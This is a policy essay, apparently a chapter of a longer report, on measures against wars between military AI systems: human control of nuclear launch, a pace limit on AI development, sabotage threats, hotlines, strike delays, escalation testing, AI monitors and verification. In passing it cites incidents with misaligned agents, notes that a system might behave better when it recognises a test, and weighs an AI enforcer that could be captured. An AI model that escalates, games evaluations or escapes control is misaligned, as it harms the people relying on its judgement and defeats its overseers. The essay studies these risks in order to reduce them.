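Grain stores and hand-operated valves would make it easier to end a war between AI systems. Most other proposals aim to stop one from starting or spreading. The table shows the status of each proposal in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Link it would break | Who must agree | How a rival could check | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Delegation | Each nuclear state, alone or with others | Hardly at all | Pledges from seven states |
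| Fail-safe reviews | Delegation | Each nuclear state alone | Only if the state shares the results | Calls for reviews that cover AI |
| Speed limits on AI development | The race | The United States and China, for full effect | Evaluators inside companies | Voluntary steps |
| Threats to sabotage a rival's AI | The race | Nobody | Not applicable | A 2025 proposal |
| Hotlines | Escalation | Both sides | By using them | A US–China channel, agreed in September |
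| Delays before automated strikes | Escalation | Both sides, or one that can afford to wait | By watching small incidents | Proposals |
| Tests for escalatory behaviour | The AI systems | Each army alone | Joint tests | Research |
| AI peacekeepers | The AI systems | Both sides | By building them together | A research idea |

### Pledges on nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. The statements differ in which stages of a launch they cover.

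| Statement | Key words | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision | Which actions are critical |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, advice and targeting |
| American defence law for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Everything before the president decides |
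| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing decisions | How much the human must check |
| Russia, 2026 (unofficial translation) | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | What roles machines may play |

Suppose a president decides in January that a machine should launch missiles if it detects a nuclear explosion on home soil, and in June it launches them. The president could claim to have made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires. The American law is stricter on this point because it also requires a person to act to carry out the decision. But it doesn't cover the period before the president decides, when an AI system could supply all the evidence.

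Governments have not agreed on what the terms for human control mean. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared understanding even of "human in the loop". Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law has no clear definition of it. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control.

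In November 2026, Trump and Xi extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding in a television interview, saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). "SI", short for superintelligence, is the administration's term for advanced AI. This covers much more than a nuclear launch, but "major" is vague. In the drone incident over the strait, each government could have argued that jamming a few radio links or destroying one jammer was minor.

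The United Nations has broader support for limits but less power to impose them. In one General Assembly vote, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In late 2025, the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Neither resolution binds states. Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether any rules would be binding. These countries are also the most able to automate a war.

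### When a person only confirms the machine's advice

The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that even a well-worded pledge might offer little protection if leaders have to rely on an AI system's assessment. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) adds that an algorithm might give commanders a list of responses that omits the most creative ones. For example, a president might choose the mildest of three strikes from a list that perhaps should have included a phone call.

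*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of the American nuclear forces described AI as "now integral" to their mission because it helps them analyse large amounts of data. That analysis could include a lot of harmless office work, and outsiders can't tell how much of it would shape a president's view of an attack.

An older case shows that requiring human approval may not prevent a mistaken attack. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after people on the ship decided to fire. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says the mistake occurred because the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system misidentified the airliner as a fighter. The navy's investigation concluded instead that the system's data were correct and that the crew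 had misread them under stress.

One proposal is fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but both assumptions may fail for AI. In the earlier example, where a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning of four missiles, a useful review would check whether any evidence reached the president without passing through the AI system.

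A state can review its own early-warning system for faults without a treaty or a rival's agreement. The results would have to stay largely secret, so they would do little to reassure a rival, but finding a fault makes the state safer even if no one else knows about it.

Armies could also make it easier for officers to disagree with a machine by secretly adding bad proposals to the machine's own and blocking any of these that an officer approves. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert. In the earlier example of automation bias, an officer reviewed 1,000 proposals, ten of them bad, and was right in only 15% of objections. Adding 50 bad proposals would raise that figure to about 52%, so objecting would no longer look like a waste of time. The method adds a little work and is unsuitable for decisions that must be made in one minute.

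### Slowing the race

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most prominent proposal to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he argued for a slowdown on the grounds that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face suggested a more capable group of misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

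In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. It would also impose a "speed limit", a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

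The proposal is mainly about losing control of AI, but it could also make a preventive war less likely. In the earlier model, the North had a 0.7 chance of winning a war and feared that this would fall. As long as it fell by less than about 0.04 a year, the North could accept peace without relying on the South's restraint. Suppose the South builds a new AI system every month, and each one lowers the North's chance by 0.01. The chance then falls by 0.12 a year, and peace depends on the South's later restraint. If the South had to wait 90 days before using each system to build the next, it would build only three a year. The North's chance would then fall by 0.03 a year, and it would have no reason to attack.

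But this works only if the speed limit binds the side that is pulling ahead. A limit on the North alone would make its decline faster. Amodei would also keep American export controls on chips for China. The controls may preserve the American lead and the room to slow down safely, but if China expected to keep falling further behind, its position would resemble that of the declining North. A speed limit that reassures both powers would probably have to come with a promise about what the leader will do with its lead.

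Critics have raised several objections to the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. Sacks would rely on product liability to discipline companies rather than require them to seek approval. Liability is a poor defence against a war between AI systems because such a war could leave no one alive to bring a claim, though it may work well for harms such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone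 does their job.

So far, American policy is closer to Sacks's view. In September, Trump and six large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may make legislation more likely, though Trump could still veto it.

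### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state could also try to stop a rival from racing ahead by threatening to wreck its AI projects. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fujimoto and Benz describe it as a regime in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance faces preventive sabotage by its rivals. The sabotage might begin with a hidden cyberattack that spoils a training run. If that failed, the attacker might strike power stations or bomb data centres.

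The proposal is attractive because it requires no signed agreement. Powers that already spy on each other and can attack each other's computers may be in this position without having chosen it. Sabotaging a training run also kills nobody. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, although Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

However, such threats could start the war they were meant to prevent, because a state would have to judge from outside whether a project was a bid for dominance. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is such a bid, and a state's spies recognise 90% of these but also mistake 10% of ordinary projects for bids. If the state attacked every project they identified, about two in three attacks would hit an ordinary project, and its owners would see the attack as unprovoked. The threat would also encourage a rival to hide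 its data centres or move them underground. The other side would then have a reason to attack before the work was finished, and this kind of first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range.

AI progress also comes in small improvements, so there may be no obvious point at which to strike, an objection raised in the RAND essay on preventive war. Covert sabotage might still gain time in an emergency, but as a permanent arrangement between nuclear powers it seems much more dangerous than a negotiated limit, even an imperfectly enforced one.

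### Hotlines and agreed delays

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement had few details. Within a week, Trump had rejected calls for broader cooperation with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November, he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Although the two governments disagree about almost every broader question, they seem willing to make narrow deals about accidents, which is encouraging for efforts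 to prevent such a war.

A person calling on a hotline can share only what they know, which would have been very little on the night of the Medicare breach. A call between people is also too slow for an exchange that lasts minutes.

Machines could send some messages themselves. Pilots of an airliner that loses its radio can set the transponder to 7600, a code that air traffic controllers everywhere understand. If the northern drone had broadcast a similar code when it lost its link over the strait, the southern system would have had some evidence against an attack. An attacker could send the code falsely, so the South shouldn't rely on it when 200 drones arrive at once. For a single drone, accepting a false code would usually do less harm than jamming everything in the area.

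Requiring each side to wait before striking the other's territory would give people time to use the hotline. In the earlier model of escalation, machines made one exchange a minute, and hostility grew about 4,000-fold in the half hour that ministers needed to gather. With a 15-minute wait before each strike, only one exchange would fit into that half hour, and hostility would grow by about a third. The rule could exempt guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

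Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers could hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. They could also give up plans for prompt retaliation, so that no leader would have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate.

A country with nuclear submarines at sea can survive an attack and still respond a day later, while one whose missiles are all in known silos may not believe it can. Helping a rival protect its forces might therefore do more to make it willing to delay firing than pressing it to sign an agreement. Compliance would be easier to observe than with most of the other proposals, at least in minor clashes, because a battery that fires after two minutes has visibly broken a 15-minute rule. But a state could follow the rule in every minor clash and still break it in a major one.

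### Testing the systems and policing them

An army can test its own AI for escalatory behaviour without anyone's permission, and after the mixed results of the crisis simulations, this seems like the least it should do. The tests could vary the countries and the wording, and include an accident that looks like an attack. Fujimoto and Benz think current safety methods can't guarantee that advanced models would be reliable in military use, where the models would also have to deal with other states' strategies.

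The number of tests limits what testing can prove. If a system gets through 1,000 simulated crises without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per crisis, at the 95% confidence level. A system with that rate would have a 26% chance of at least one serious failure in 100 real crises. This assumes that the simulations resemble reality and that the system doesn't behave better because it recognises a test.

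Rivals could also run some tests together. The North and the South might agree on 200 invented incidents, connect their systems to a neutral simulator and see whether either side fired first. Neither would have to reveal its code, but each would learn something about the other's likely behaviour, and a hostile general might use the results to find out how far the other system could be pushed. Joint tests would be a confidence-building measure, a kind of measure that relies on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that such measures could come first.

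A more ambitious idea, from Critch and Krueger, is to use AI systems to detect violent relationships between other AI systems and perhaps keep the peace. A modest version would only monitor them. With access to both sides' records, it could have told the two governments that the drone had lost its link and that the jamming was a precaution. UN observers on ceasefire lines do similar work more slowly, with the consent of both sides.

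A stronger version, an enforcer, could stop the fighting by, for instance, disabling weapons or cutting links to them, but this would give it power over both armies. If it failed or someone captured it, the danger would come from a single system that nobody could counterbalance, as in the better-known AI catastrophe scenario. The two powers would also have to agree in advance on what counts as violence. If one moved missile batteries to protect a convoy, the other might see preparation for an attack. For these reasons, the monitor seems much more useful than the enforcer in the near future. The main difficulty is that each side would have to open its military records to a machine that the other side had helped to build.

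### Why AI limits are hard to verify

Nuclear arms control has relied on what inspectors can count or measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads, without dismantling either missile. No comparable measurement exists for AI, because researchers can't yet interpret neural networks well enough to give experts on both sides conclusive evidence.

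AI also lacks several features that made nuclear weapons easier to control. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies compete to build AI. Nuclear weapons need large, conspicuous factories, and their technology changed slowly, over decades.

Engineers can copy or alter software quickly. Copying a two-terabyte model over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection takes less than half an hour. An inspector might confirm on Monday that a drone fleet needs a person's approval to fire, and an engineer might remove the requirement on Tuesday by changing one setting. Inspectors who stayed permanently could notice the change, but they would also learn how the fleet chose its targets and where it was weak. AI systems that try to make commitments by sharing their code face the same difficulty.

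Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose the two powers play the earlier game of missile batteries once a month, and each values a month's payoff at 0.9 times the previous month's. If both hold back, each gets 3 a month. A side that secretly advances gets 4 a month until the other finds out, and 1 a month from then on. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least 11 months, so inspectors who need half a year to discover a violation would be good enough.

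Later punishment would not deter cheating if six months of it could win the contest outright. Inspectors would have to find the violation before it gave the cheat a decisive lead. This is another reason to slow the race, since the same inspectors would be more effective at a slower pace.

The physical parts of a military AI system are the most promising places to begin. Two states could agree that a launch requires two people to turn keys, with no electronic bypass, and let inspectors check the wiring of a sample of launchers. They could also count large data centres and the power stations that supply them, although chips can serve several purposes. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any limit on pace, and compares them to the supervisors that some governments place inside banks. This could work within one country, but it seems less likely that China would admit an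 American evaluator to a military laboratory, or that the United States would admit a Chinese one. Amodei acknowledges that checking compliance abroad would be difficult.

Political conditions are also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, so the countries with the most experience of arms control no longer have a treaty limit even on weapons they know how to count. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) concludes that states should manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves, because international limits on AI are hard to verify.

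### Whether restraint by one side invites defeat

One objection to self-imposed limits is that if the North keeps people in charge and the South doesn't, the North may lose the war. In the earlier table, when two powers were equally strong and only one held back, that side had a 1% chance of winning. Leaders can take this risk seriously without being reckless. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, also writes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Trump has described the stakes more bluntly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

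The strength of this objection depends on the kind of restraint. Slower development reduces a state's lead, and requiring human approval to fire at incoming missiles could lead to the loss of ships. But a state with well-protected nuclear forces gives up almost nothing by keeping a person in charge of launch, since it could still retaliate after an hour's delay. Fail-safe reviews and tests for escalation may even make an army stronger, because a weapon that treats a lost drone as an attack is unreliable.

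Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on AI safety, both alone and with others, rather than race to superintelligence. They argue that at most one side can win the race, that the winner may not be the United States, and that a winner gains nothing if it loses control of its AI. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race, so an American rush could prompt it to start. Their reading of China could be wrong or become outdated within months, so a government that relies on it would want to keep checking.

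Restraint can also be partial. A power that is six months ahead could use three of those months for safety work and still be first. But neither side can easily count what the other has, so a leader may believe its lead is two weeks when it is a year, and refuse to slow down for that reason alone. It would help if the leader had better intelligence about its rival, or if the rival were willing to show how far behind it was. Few governments would volunteer that information, particularly if they feared the leader might attack.
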